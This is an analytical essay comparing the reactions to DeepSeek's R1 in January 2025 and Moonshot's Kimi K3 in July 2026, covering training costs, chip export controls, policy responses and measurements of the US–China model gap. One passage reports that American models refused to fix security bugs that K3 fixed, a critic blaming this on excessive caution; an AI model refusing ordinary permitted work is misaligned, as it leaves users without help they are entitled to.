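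American developers have the same difficulty reporting costs. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open American model, gives a training cost of $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour, but warns that this mostly covers using the best recipe, not finding it. DeepSeek put the cost of the extra training for R1 even lower, at $294,000 for 147,000 chip-hours, but published this figure only in September 2025, long after the panic.

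### Why the reaction came late

The $5.576 million figure for V3's cost had been public since 26 December, so investors who sold because of it when the market fell on 27 January were reacting to month-old information.

With R1, DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could match OpenAI's newest kind of model within months. Garrison Lovely noted in The Obsolete Newsletter that DeepSeek charged users about 27 times less for R1 than OpenAI charged for o1. People could also try R1 for free and watch it reason, whereas OpenAI showed o1 users little more than the final answer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suspected that this was one of the main reasons for the attention, although R1 had also been out for a week by then.

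On 21 January, Trump had presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the software company Oracle to spend $500 billion on American data centres. This probably added to the shock, because few people can judge whether $5.6 million is cheap for a language model, and Stargate gave them a much larger figure to compare it with.

Investors also had to guess what other investors knew. A fund manager who read the V3 report over Christmas had little reason to sell Nvidia while others were still buying. Once the app topped the charts, that manager could assume other investors had heard of DeepSeek and might sell.

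Politicians were slower still to learn of the releases. On 27 January Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, spoke of "today's announcement from China" (Schumer (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*), apparently mistaking the day the market fell for the day of the announcement. The reaction was so strong in large part because few people had been paying attention, so its size is a poor measure of how much DeepSeek had achieved.

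### The Sputnik comparison

On Sunday 26 January, the investor Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Schumer took up the phrase in a speech on 28 January, which Senate Democrats published as *Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Need To Expand Bipartisan Efforts*. He said that China was catching up, and that R1 was nothing compared with what would happen if China reached AGI first.

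Andreessen and Schumer had compared R1 to a national defeat, but Trump was calmer and talked mostly about prices. He told House Republicans that R1 should be a "wake-up call" for American industry, but also that a cheaper method could be good because companies would not have to spend billions (The Hill's *Trump*).

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the world's first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957. Many Americans who had thought Soviet technology backward changed their minds within days. They had good reason, because a rocket that could put a satellite into orbit could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within a year President Eisenhower and Congress had created NASA and put much more money into teaching science.

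Many Americans then wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range missiles. An official panel, the Gaither committee, warned of this in November 1957, and in 1958 American intelligence thought the Soviets could have 500 of the missiles by 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his campaign for president, but there was no such gap. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed Soviet launch sites, intelligence analysts cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high. Eisenhower had doubted the gap all along, partly because of photographs from secret spy planes that he could not mention in public. Kennedy's government still built 1,000 new missiles.

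R1 showed that DeepSeek's engineers could make a good reasoning model, but it could not show how many chips Chinese companies had for training larger models or serving millions of users. Sputnik, likewise, was strong evidence that the Soviet Union could build a powerful rocket but weak evidence about how many it had built.

The Sputnik comparison fails in other ways. The Soviet Union had done something America had not, whereas DeepSeek had matched a product that OpenAI had announced four months before. In *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, Huw Roberts saw few meaningful parallels. He pointed out that Western companies had already experimented with many of DeepSeek's techniques and could build on its published work with far more computing power. Yasir Atalan wrote in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough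 Is Redefining AI Race* that R1 depended on American chips, while Sputnik had owed little to American technology. Sputnik was also a government project, while R1 came from a hedge fund manager's research company and is therefore much weaker evidence of what its government wants.

Roberts thought China could still surprise America, but probably not with a better chatbot. Chinese companies might use cheap models so widely in factories and offices that American policymakers would slowly realise they had backed the wrong approach. Chinese researchers might also succeed with a different kind of AI that American companies were neglecting, such as systems modelled more closely on the brain.

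### Had China caught up?

Hetzner wrote on the morning of the market fall that R1 suggested China had caught up with the United States and might be about to overtake it. The comparison with OpenAI's o1 gave this view some support, but OpenAI had announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out.

Amodei argued against this view in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay published two days after the fall. He thought V3 was the real innovation and R1 was much less interesting. In his view, V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, though it was clearly worse at practical programming. He argued that R1 looked level with o1 because reasoning models were so new that a company could make huge gains by spending $1 million instead of $100,000 on the extra training. For a short time, any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model. Amodei expected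 this to end once companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the same step.

Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had been campaigning for tighter chip controls, so he had reason both to belittle its models and to call China a threat. But DeepSeek's own figure of $294,000 later supported his guess that making R1 from V3 was very cheap.

Even on Amodei's estimate, many people had badly overestimated how far behind China was. Alibaba's chairman had said in April 2024 that Chinese companies were possibly two years behind. Anyone who still believed this in January 2025 should have cut the figure by more than a year. That is a large change in beliefs about China's pace, though it still leaves China behind. Measurements over a longer period estimate the gap better than any single release can.

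In the same weeks, three other Chinese laboratories announced models that they said could match or beat o1. Some Americans also drew conclusions about Beijing's intent from these releases, and Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably orchestrated them. But the Lunar New Year fell on 29 January, and Chinese companies like to finish work before the holiday. The laboratories were also all copying a product that OpenAI had shown in September, so they were likely to finish at about the same time. Without other evidence of coordination, the timing should not have changed anyone's view of the Chinese state much.

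### Had the export controls failed?

Atalan wrote that DeepSeek had released R1 "contrary to what export controls promised", and other analysts went further. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published by the Washington think tank Brookings, argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI, because engineers short of chips were learning to use them more efficiently.

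The dates weaken this argument. The H800, which Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the 2022 rule, stayed legal in China until October 2023. Roberts wrote that DeepSeek had bought its H800s before then. V3 is therefore good evidence that the first rule had a loophole, but the Commerce Department closed it 14 months before V3 came out. A model trained on older chips could not show whether the stricter rule was working.

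DeepSeek also reportedly had more chips than the headlines suggested. Amodei cited a report that it owned 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H800, the banned H100 and the weaker H20, which was still legal. He estimated that they had cost about $1 billion and that the large American companies had only two or three times as many. If the report was right, some of DeepSeek's H100s must have been smuggled.

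Whether the controls had failed depends on what they were for. Jake Sullivan had wanted "as large of a lead as possible" in 2022, and by that standard a lead of seven to ten months after more than two years of controls is disappointing. Amodei wanted the controls to keep China from getting the millions of chips he thought would be needed for AI better than nearly all people at nearly everything. He expected such AI in 2026 or 2027, so by his standard the controls had not yet been properly tested. He argued that a smuggler can hide $1 billion worth of chips but not $100 billion worth.

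According to Roberts, Liang had named access to chips as his company's biggest challenge. This casts doubt on the argument that the controls were helping him, and on Amodei's claim that DeepSeek was not much more short of chips than American companies. Amodei probably also went too far in saying the controls were not the main reason for DeepSeek's innovations, since its engineers had designed part of V3's training around the H800's slow links. But American companies could copy those methods and use them on better chips, so a shortage may make engineers more inventive without helping their country catch up.

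Few of the American analysts who wrote about DeepSeek that winter wanted to abolish export controls. Atalan wanted narrower rules and better enforcement, and expected a chip shortage to limit how many users Chinese companies could serve. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) called for smarter controls.

### Did frontier AI need far less compute?

Investors sold Nvidia mainly because they thought AI companies might need fewer chips. They had heard that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions, but this compares the cost of one training run with a company's whole budget. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of its best models at the time. If DeepSeek's chips had cost $1 billion, the $5.6 million training cost was equal to less than 1% of its hardware spending.

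Amodei argued that even the true saving was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, so a model as good as the best American ones of a year earlier should cost a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse than those models by enough to halve the expected cost again, to one-eighth. V3's cost of $5.6 million would therefore be on trend if Sonnet had cost $45 million. If Sonnet cost less, V3 was more expensive than the trend predicted.

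The argument depends heavily on the fourfold rate. In 2020 Amodei's team published an estimate of 1.68-fold a year, which counted only gains from better algorithms. At that rate, V3 should have cost about 30% as much as Sonnet, or $13 million if Sonnet cost $45 million, and DeepSeek would have beaten the trend easily. The true rate was probably well above 1.68, since hardware also improves, but Amodei did not show that it was four.

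He also predicted that American companies would soon achieve similar savings, and they did. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists 2.1 million H100 hours for training gpt-oss, the open-weight model OpenAI released in August 2025. That is fewer hours than V3 took, although H100s have faster links between chips than the hardware used for V3.

Even a large gain in efficiency need not reduce demand for chips. A company with $100 million that learns to train twice as efficiently can save half its money, or spend it all and get a better model. Amodei expected companies to spend it all, because better models were worth so much. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a Victorian economist who saw that more efficient steam engines had led Britain to burn more coal. If the price of a task falls by half and people do three times as many tasks, total spending rises by half. Microsoft's chief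 executive, Satya Nadella, made the same argument, according to Fortune (2025). R1 gave it some support, because a model that reasons at length needs many more chips to answer each question.

The companies that bought the chips did not cut back. In the two weeks after the market fall, Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced plans to invest $75 billion in 2025, and Amazon about $100 billion. Together with Microsoft and Meta, they spent at least $350 billion that year. Nvidia's shares had recovered the whole loss by June, and in July it became the first company worth $4 trillion. Share prices moved for many other reasons in those months, including Trump's tariffs, so the recovery alone proves little. The spending is better evidence, though it shows only what the companies believed the technology required. Although it was becoming much cheaper to match the previous year's best model, the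 same was not true of building the next year's.

Amodei's essay left out one reason for investors to worry, which was that DeepSeek's weights were open. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out the omission in a post of 29 January (Willison (2025), in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*). Anyone could download R1 and sell access to it, which pushes prices down regardless of what the training cost. Lovely thought this would make it harder for American AI companies to ever become profitable. If he was right, V3 could badly hurt DeepSeek's rivals even if it was exactly on trend.

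### What changed in Washington

Meyer (2025) wrote on 28 January that the administration seemed as surprised by DeepSeek as investors were. But the administration had already made the decisions that look most like a response to DeepSeek.

| Date in 2025 | Decision | Could DeepSeek have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Joe Biden's order on AI safety | No, R1 came out the same day |
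| 21 January | Trump presents Stargate | No |
| 23 January | Trump orders an AI action plan within 180 days | Very unlikely |
| 24 January | Meta announces investment of up to $65 billion for the year | Unlikely |
| April | The government requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Partly |
| April | A House committee publishes a report on DeepSeek | Yes |
| July | The White House publishes the AI Action Plan | In some details |

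A report by the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China and copying American models. It also accused the company of censoring politically sensitive answers without telling users (*Analysis of LLM Bias* (2025)). The committee criticised Nvidia for designing chips "while skirting US export controls" and asked whether restricted chips were reaching China through Singapore. Several American states banned DeepSeek's app from government devices.

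Amodei had asked in January for a ban on the H20, a chip better suited to running finished models than to training them. The April licence requirement amounted to a ban, and R1 probably strengthened the case for it by showing how much chip time reasoning models use. But if DeepSeek had persuaded the White House that chip sales to China were dangerous, that view had changed by July, when the government told Nvidia that it would grant the licences.

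The AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, came out on 23 July and promised less regulation, faster permits for data centres and power plants, and help for companies selling American AI abroad. These measures fit the order Trump signed on 23 January, before the market fell. DeepSeek's influence is easier to see in the plan's support for American open-weight models and in the requirement that the Commerce Department test Chinese models for party propaganda and censorship.

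Companies reacted faster. Meta reportedly set up four "war rooms" of engineers to find out how DeepSeek had trained its models. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called R1 impressive and said that he would bring forward some releases. OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller version of o3, on 31 January, but on 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had already promised it for around that date. His remark about bringing releases forward is not evidence of racing, since it does not show that OpenAI gave up any caution. A few days after the fall, he admitted that OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models. Its release of the open gpt-oss models six months later is probably the clearest change in American conduct traceable to DeepSeek.

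US policy changed little because the country's leaders already wanted to win the AI competition with China. Trump and Schumer both used DeepSeek to argue for more effort, but Schumer had made AI a priority in the previous Congress, and Trump had backed Stargate six days before the market fell.

### China's response

Chinese state media presented R1 as a victory over US chip controls. In February the state news agency Xinhua described the model as *héng kōng chū shì*, an arrival out of nowhere, and claimed that it had put China in the lead. In March Xinhua accused the United States of trying to strangle Chinese industry, and wrote that DeepSeek had shattered the illusion that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI. The claim that China led was wrong, for the reasons given above, and was a great change from March 2023, when China's science minister had said the country might need some time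 to catch up with OpenAI.

The Chinese public probably learned more from DeepSeek than American specialists did. Few people in China had been able to use ChatGPT, but anyone could use DeepSeek's app. Wang Xingfu, a philosopher at Fudan University, wrote in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* (2025) that DeepSeek had brought AI enlightenment to the whole population on an unprecedented scale and shocked American companies and markets. He noted that online portals, cloud platforms and government systems had already adopted its models.

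Chinese leaders noticed Liang before American investors did. He attended a meeting with Premier Li Qiang on 20 January, the day R1 came out. On 17 February Xi Jinping held a meeting with leading entrepreneurs, his first of that kind since 2018. Liang attended, along with the heads of Huawei, Tencent, the carmaker BYD and the robot maker Unitree. So did Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, who had largely disappeared from public life after criticising financial regulators in 2020. The guest list suggests that Xi mainly wanted to reassure private business after several years of harsh regulation. DeepSeek was a good example of what private companies could do for the country, but the meeting was not about AGI.

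A week later Alibaba announced plans to invest at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) in computing and AI infrastructure over three years. Like its American counterparts, Alibaba responded to a cheap model by planning to buy more hardware.

The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of February that Chinese officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. They reportedly feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that American authorities might detain them as bargaining chips, as Canada had detained a Huawei executive at Washington's request in 2018. By March, some DeepSeek staff had reportedly handed in their passports. Beijing did not announce these limits, and it is hard to tell how widely they applied.

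Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum had cited the free movement of researchers as one sign that no race to AGI was under way. If the reports of travel limits are true, they weaken that evidence. But DeepSeek kept publishing its weights and methods, which a government running a secret race would surely have stopped before it restricted researchers' travel. The limits fit a government that had discovered it had something valuable but did not yet know what to do with it.

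Singer and Sheehan (2025) find in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese policy has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it since 2017, depending partly on how strong China thinks it is relative to other countries. If they are right, greater confidence might lead Beijing to tighten its rules, whereas most Americans who compared DeepSeek to Sputnik expected Beijing to speed up.

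### One chip, four readings

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder compared how people in the two countries talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1's release. They collected American government texts, articles from Xinhua's website, and discussions on the American forum Reddit and the Chinese forum Zhihu, so that they had an official and a popular source on each side. They then looked at how each group connected something physical, such as a chip, a data centre or a file of model weights, to a political story. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, summarise what each made of the Nvidia chips behind R1:

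| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Officials or state media | A chokepoint that leaks | A blockade that failed |
| Online public | A reason to watch Nvidia's share price | A sign that China still depends on Nvidia's software |

American officials saw a good Chinese model trained on a weakened chip as a reason to tighten export controls, while Xinhua took it as proof that controls only force Chinese companies to innovate. American officials also argued that efficient Chinese models made it more urgent to build power plants and data centres. Engineers who celebrated R1 on Zhihu were more sober than Xinhua, pointing out that DeepSeek still relied on Nvidia's CUDA software.

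Liu and Widder describe a circle in which officials use talk of a race to justify spending and restrictions, then cite the results as proof of the race. One test for this is whether people would have drawn the same conclusion if DeepSeek had produced a bad model. If so, they did not learn it from R1. American officials could have said that a bad model showed the controls were working and should stay, and Xinhua could have said that American bullying made self-reliance urgent.

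The comparison is limited evidence of what people believed. It begins after the release, so it cannot show who changed their mind. Xinhua publishes what the party wants people to read, which may differ from what the leadership thinks, and Zhihu's moderators remove comments that the authorities would dislike. Reddit's users are not typical Americans, and many are not American. Liu and Widder also claim more than their evidence supports when they write that the race is not a fact the commentary describes. Their sources show how people used the idea of a race, but not whether companies and governments would have behaved differently without it.

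The claim about how long the idea has lasted is better supported. People in Washington and Silicon Valley have responded to each major Chinese model since R1, including Kimi K3 in July 2026, by asking who is winning.

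## Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up whose investors include Alibaba and Tencent, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 (17 July in Beijing), almost eighteen months after DeepSeek's models shook American markets. Much of the reaction resembled the earlier one. Chip shares fell, and a White House adviser warned that America could lose the AI race. Comparing the two episodes helps to show what Americans had learned from the first.

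K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek's V3, and Moonshot promised to publish its weights by 27 July. No company had offered a larger open-weight model. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model uses 104 billion parameters for each token, compared with V3's 37 billion, so it needs almost three times as much computing per token.

In its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI ranked K3's overall performance behind that of two American models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and admitted "a noticeable gap in user experience."

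The claim that K3 had beaten them came from Arena, a company that shows people the work of two unnamed models and asks which they prefer. Arena ranked K3 first in front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. K3 scored 1,678 and Fable 5 scored 1,634, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*. These are Elo scores, a system borrowed from chess, and a 44-point lead means that people should prefer K3's work about 56% of the time:

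1 / (1 + 10^(−44/400)) ≈ 0.56

That is a narrow lead in one kind of work. On broader tests, Vals AI ranked K3 second, behind Fable 5, and Artificial Analysis found it comparable to two slightly older American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to the Reuters story *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils 'world's largest' open AI model Kimi K3* (The Straits Times, 2026).

Some Americans made much stronger claims than Moonshot did. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the lead was gone. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, as writing that a gap of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". But the American model Fable 5 was already about six weeks old. If K3 was still weaker overall, no Chinese company had yet matched Fable 5, so the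 gap was longer than about six weeks.

### How surprising was it?

Moonshot was much better known in America than DeepSeek had been before January 2025. The maker of Cursor, a popular American coding tool, had acknowledged building one of its main products on an earlier Kimi model, and in February Anthropic had publicly accused Moonshot of copying Claude (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*).

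Another Chinese company, Z.ai, had released a strong model, GLM-5.2, a month earlier. The Reuters story credited GLM-5.2 with undermining the consensus that China was at least six months behind, the same belief Fedasiuk thought K3 had overturned. Anyone who had taken GLM-5.2 seriously therefore had less reason to change their view when K3 came out.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *On Kimi K3* that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models. The score was unofficial, and he thought K3 did better on tests than it would in practical use. If the score is right, someone who had extended the trend line would have predicted K3's score and had no reason to revise their forecast, although a steady trend can still be alarming.

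### The fall in chip shares

Nvidia's shares fell 2.21% on Friday 17 July and the Nasdaq index fell 1.4%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks slide as semiconductors slip into technical bear market* (2026). The main index of American chip companies closed 20% below its recent peak. Nvidia's one-day fall in January 2025 was much larger, at 17%.

Even the smaller fall was only partly due to K3. InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, blamed K3 for the sell-off and put the chip index's loss for the week at about 10%. But K3 came out on the Thursday, so it could not have caused losses earlier in the week. ABC News' *What to know about the AI chip stock selloff* (2026) did not mention K3 and attributed Friday's fall to higher spending plans at the chipmaker TSMC, profit-taking after a long rise, and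 fears of higher interest rates. Chip shares had already been falling on and off for a month.

K3 also gave investors less reason than R1 to think that AI companies would need fewer chips. R1 had been far cheaper to use than its American rival, but K3 cost about half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol and was the most expensive Chinese model yet, according to Bank of America figures that O'Brien cites. Moonshot estimated that K3 turned computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, its model from a year earlier, which is within the range of Dario Amodei's estimates for an ordinary year. Much of the improvement probably came from making the model bigger.

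A model of this size is also hard to run. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and Moonshot recommends systems of at least 64 chips. Lango (2026), in *Wall Street Misread Kimi K3*, wrote that K3 ran short of chips soon after launch and argued that cheaper models might increase demand for hardware. The shortage may have come from a brief rush of new users, and Lango was writing for technology investors. Still, the shortage fits what Yasir Atalan predicted after R1.

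Other sceptics agreed that investors had drawn the wrong conclusion. The technology analyst Patrick Moorhead called the response an "overreaction shockingly similar" to the one in 2025, though he thought K3 threatened the revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. The fund manager Gavin Baker also expected companies selling closed AI models to suffer, but he expected chipmakers to gain.

### What Americans wanted done

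The day after the launch, David Sacks, who co-chaired President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He blamed bans on new data centres and proposals that federal agencies approve models before release. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) noted that he had recommended light regulation for years. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed letting the government block models that failed independent safety tests, and K3 gave Sacks a new argument against the idea.

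Others also saw Kimi K3 as support for views they already held. The Next Web's *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows "how you lose"* quotes the investor Vinod Khosla, who said American immigration policy was scaring away talent. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate why American cloud companies were on course to spend about $1 trillion in 2027, eight times as much as Chinese ones. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

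Sacks had some reason to worry, since the US government had abruptly withdrawn Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos over security concerns a month before K3. But the two models that beat K3 overall were American, so K3's release was poor evidence that regulation had cost America the lead. Sacks also complained that K3 had fixed 15 security bugs that American models refused to work on. The security expert Alex Stamos replied that the administration's alarm, which Sacks had defended, had forced companies to make their models so cautious (Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*).

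### The chip allegation

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of breaking the export controls. He wrote that it had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used more of them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan (2026), in *White House*). The GB300 belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell line, which American companies may not sell to Chinese firms.

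Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5, which means training its own model on Fable's answers. Kratsios presented no evidence that Moonshot had used those answers to train K3, and researchers disagreed about whether it had had time to do so (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Six weeks was probably too short to build a model of this size around Fable's answers, but it could have been enough to use them in the last stages of training.

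China rejected the claims and insisted its AI companies had made their progress independently (The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026)). Moonshot and Nvidia did not answer The Next Web's requests for comment. At the end of July, ChinaTechNews' commentary *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) reported that neither company had yet publicly addressed the chip allegation. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did say that America should embrace Chinese models instead of banning them. Moonshot had not disclosed what hardware it used to train K3, though it is a partner of Huawei.

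The allegation affects what K3 shows about the controls. If it is true, Moonshot needed Nvidia's best chips and found a way around the rules, so K3 is evidence of weak enforcement, not Chinese independence. K3 therefore gave Americans who believed Kratsios no reason to think China could do without American hardware. If the allegation is false, Moonshot came close to the American frontier with older, legal or Chinese-made chips, and the controls were holding China back less than their supporters hoped.

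Ferreira (2026) added in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* that the purchases would also have broken Chinese import rules. To help its own chipmakers, Beijing was by then discouraging the use of Nvidia chips. A company that evaded both governments would look more like a business rushing to compete than part of a race between states, unless Chinese officials had quietly allowed the purchases.

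### What the government did

In June, before K3, an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's export blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

K3 increased the pressure to act. *Kimi K3 under fire, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported that the government was investigating Moonshot by 23 July, and *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported that a debate about banning Chinese open models had spread through Silicon Valley by the end of the month. A ban would be hard to enforce once the weights were public, since people elsewhere could still download them. The ChinaTechNews commentary also warned that a crackdown could undo progress in safety talks with China. Trump and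 Xi held talks that September.

In late November, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would divert advanced chips but did not assert that any diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Most of the companies belong to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based group. One is a subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026).

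Neither account connects the decision with K3, and Moonshot was not on the list. The apparent link is that Kratsios had mentioned Thailand and that Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot. Investigators had opened the Megaspeed case in 2024, so K3 could at most have sped up the decision.

### Hours before Xi's speech

K3 came out a few hours before Xi Jinping opened the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. O'Brien thought the timing was probably no coincidence. Xi said AI should be "a symphony of global cooperation" and not one country's solo performance.

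Moonshot very likely chose the date with the conference in mind. It had a stand there, and it launched K3 before the weights were ready and with only one of three planned settings for how long the model thinks. A company would do this without any instruction from the state, because the conference draws reporters and customers from around the world. Moonshot had other reasons to hurry. It was reportedly raising $2 billion before a possible stock market listing, and its rival MiniMax was preparing a model of almost the same size.

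The timing is therefore good evidence that Moonshot wanted attention, but almost no evidence that Xi's government directed the release. Officials may have known about it in advance and welcomed it, since an open model suited Xi's message. Even if they did, that would not show that they had paid for K3, set its goals or decided to race to AGI.

### Did the second shock have less force?

| | DeepSeek, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
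|---|---|---|
| Earlier warning | V3, a month before, which few people noticed | GLM-5.2, a month before, which the industry noticed |
| Delay before shares fell | A week after R1 | A day |
| Nvidia's fall in one day | 17% | 2.2% |
| Recovery | By June | Chip shares recovered partly that afternoon |
| Conclusion about export controls | They had failed, or had a loophole | Moonshot had evaded them |
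| Policies demanded | Tighter chip controls, more American effort | Less regulation, better enforcement, a ban on Chinese models |

Investors reacted faster the second time but much less strongly. They may already have expected China to be close, or they may have remembered that those who sold Nvidia in January 2025 missed a full recovery within five months. Either would make the fall smaller, so share prices don't show which explanation is right.

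The political language was as strong as before. One likely reason is that commentators face few consequences for wrongly announcing the end of America's lead, whereas investors lose money when they panic wrongly. Fedasiuk at least revised a number. Sacks asked for the policy he had always wanted. Had K3 failed, he could have argued for the same policy by saying that free American companies were winning and Washington should leave them alone.

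*Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* (Li, 2026) reports that Chinese officials and state media described the allegations against Moonshot as part of an American effort to contain Chinese AI. They had described the 2022 chip controls in much the same way. They may still have been learning from new evidence. An official who is already 95% sure that the US is trying to contain Chinese AI, and then sees evidence that is twice as likely if this is true as if it is false, should become about 97% sure. Outside observers cannot distinguish such a small change from a refusal to learn.

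How people respond to evidence against a settled belief is a better test. In June the White House decided to spare DeepSeek and 100 other companies, which counted against the Chinese belief that the United States was trying to contain China. Moonshot also admitted that K3 trailed two American models, although many Americans believed their country's lead was gone. Neither seems to have had much effect on what people said in July.

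## How far apart the two countries' models were

From GPT-4's release in March 2023 to August 2026, no Chinese company released a model that was the best in the world overall. Epoch AI, an American research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The gap grew for more than a year after DeepSeek released R1, while many people thought it was disappearing.

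### Measuring the lag in months

Companies report results on different tests, so a plain average would flatter a model that had taken easy ones. Epoch uses item response theory, a method from the study of exams, to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty together:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(ability − difficulty)))

A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope *s* is high if the test separates strong models sharply from weak ones. Epoch calculates the lag in months by taking the best Chinese model on a given day and counting back to the last time the leading American model was no better.

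That analysis stops in December 2025, but Epoch AI has also published scores up to August 2026, with a trend line through the record-setting models since September 2024, all of them American. The line passed R1's score of 139.7 in mid-November 2024, about two months before R1 came out. The table repeats this calculation for later Chinese models. The two 2024 models scored too low for the line, so the table uses the release dates of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, American models of about the same ability.

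| Released | Best Chinese model | Americans reached its level | Months behind | Points behind the best American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 | March 2023 | 14 | 3.0 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5 | May 2024 | 4 | 7.6 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | November 2024 | 2 | 3.0 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3 | March 2025 | 4 | 2.7 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | April 2025 | 6 | 4.2 |
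| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | June 2025 | 7 | 6.9 |
| April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | August 2025 | 8 | 7.6 |
| May 2026 | Qwen3.7-Max | November 2025 | 6 | 8.2 |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | February 2026 | 5 | 5.2 |

Chinese models did most of their catching up in 2024, before the public had heard of DeepSeek. Slow American progress made this easier. GPT-4o scored only 2.6 points higher than GPT-4 had 14 months earlier, so a small Chinese improvement was enough to cut the lag by ten months.

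R1 then cut the lag to about two months, the shortest in the table, so the people who panicked in January 2025 were reacting to a real jump. The narrower gap didn't last, as Dario Amodei had expected, and by April 2026 the lag was almost eight months. Hardly anyone noticed, because the lag grew gradually and reporters had no single event to cover.

K3 was less of a break from the previous trend than R1 had been. Chinese models' lag behind US models had already begun to shrink in May with Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, and China was still further behind after K3 than it had been after R1.

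The lag grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model comes out, so any Chinese release can easily look like a sudden leap. On 15 July 2026, the best Chinese model was at a level that American models had passed more than eight months earlier. A day later, after a new Chinese release, the lag was five months. To avoid this distortion, the table compares one release day with another.

The scores are uncertain. At the ends of Epoch's 90% ranges, R1 was one to four months behind, Kimi K2.6 six to nine, and K3 three to seven. It is therefore fairly certain that the gap widened after R1, but part of the narrowing before K3 could be noise.

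### What other testers found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing office, applies a similar statistical method to tests it selects itself. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. Epoch's line puts the same model nine months behind.

On CAISI's scale, every 200 additional points triple a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro, so its odds are 12 or 13 times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

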